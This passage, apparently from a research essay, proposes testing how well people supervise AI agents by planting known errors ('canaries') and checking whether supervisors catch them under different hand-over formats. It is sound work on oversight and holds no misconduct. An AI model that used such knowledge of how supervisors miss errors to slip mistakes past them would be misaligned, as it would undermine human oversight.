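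To compare these designs fairly, researchers could use what Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, known errors planted to see whether a supervisor notices them. They could give several groups the same unfinished task with the same hidden mistake, and vary only what the agent hands over. They would record how long people took to make their next decision, whether it was right and whether they found the mistake. Measuring speed alone would favour the short summary, even if nobody who read it noticed the mistake.
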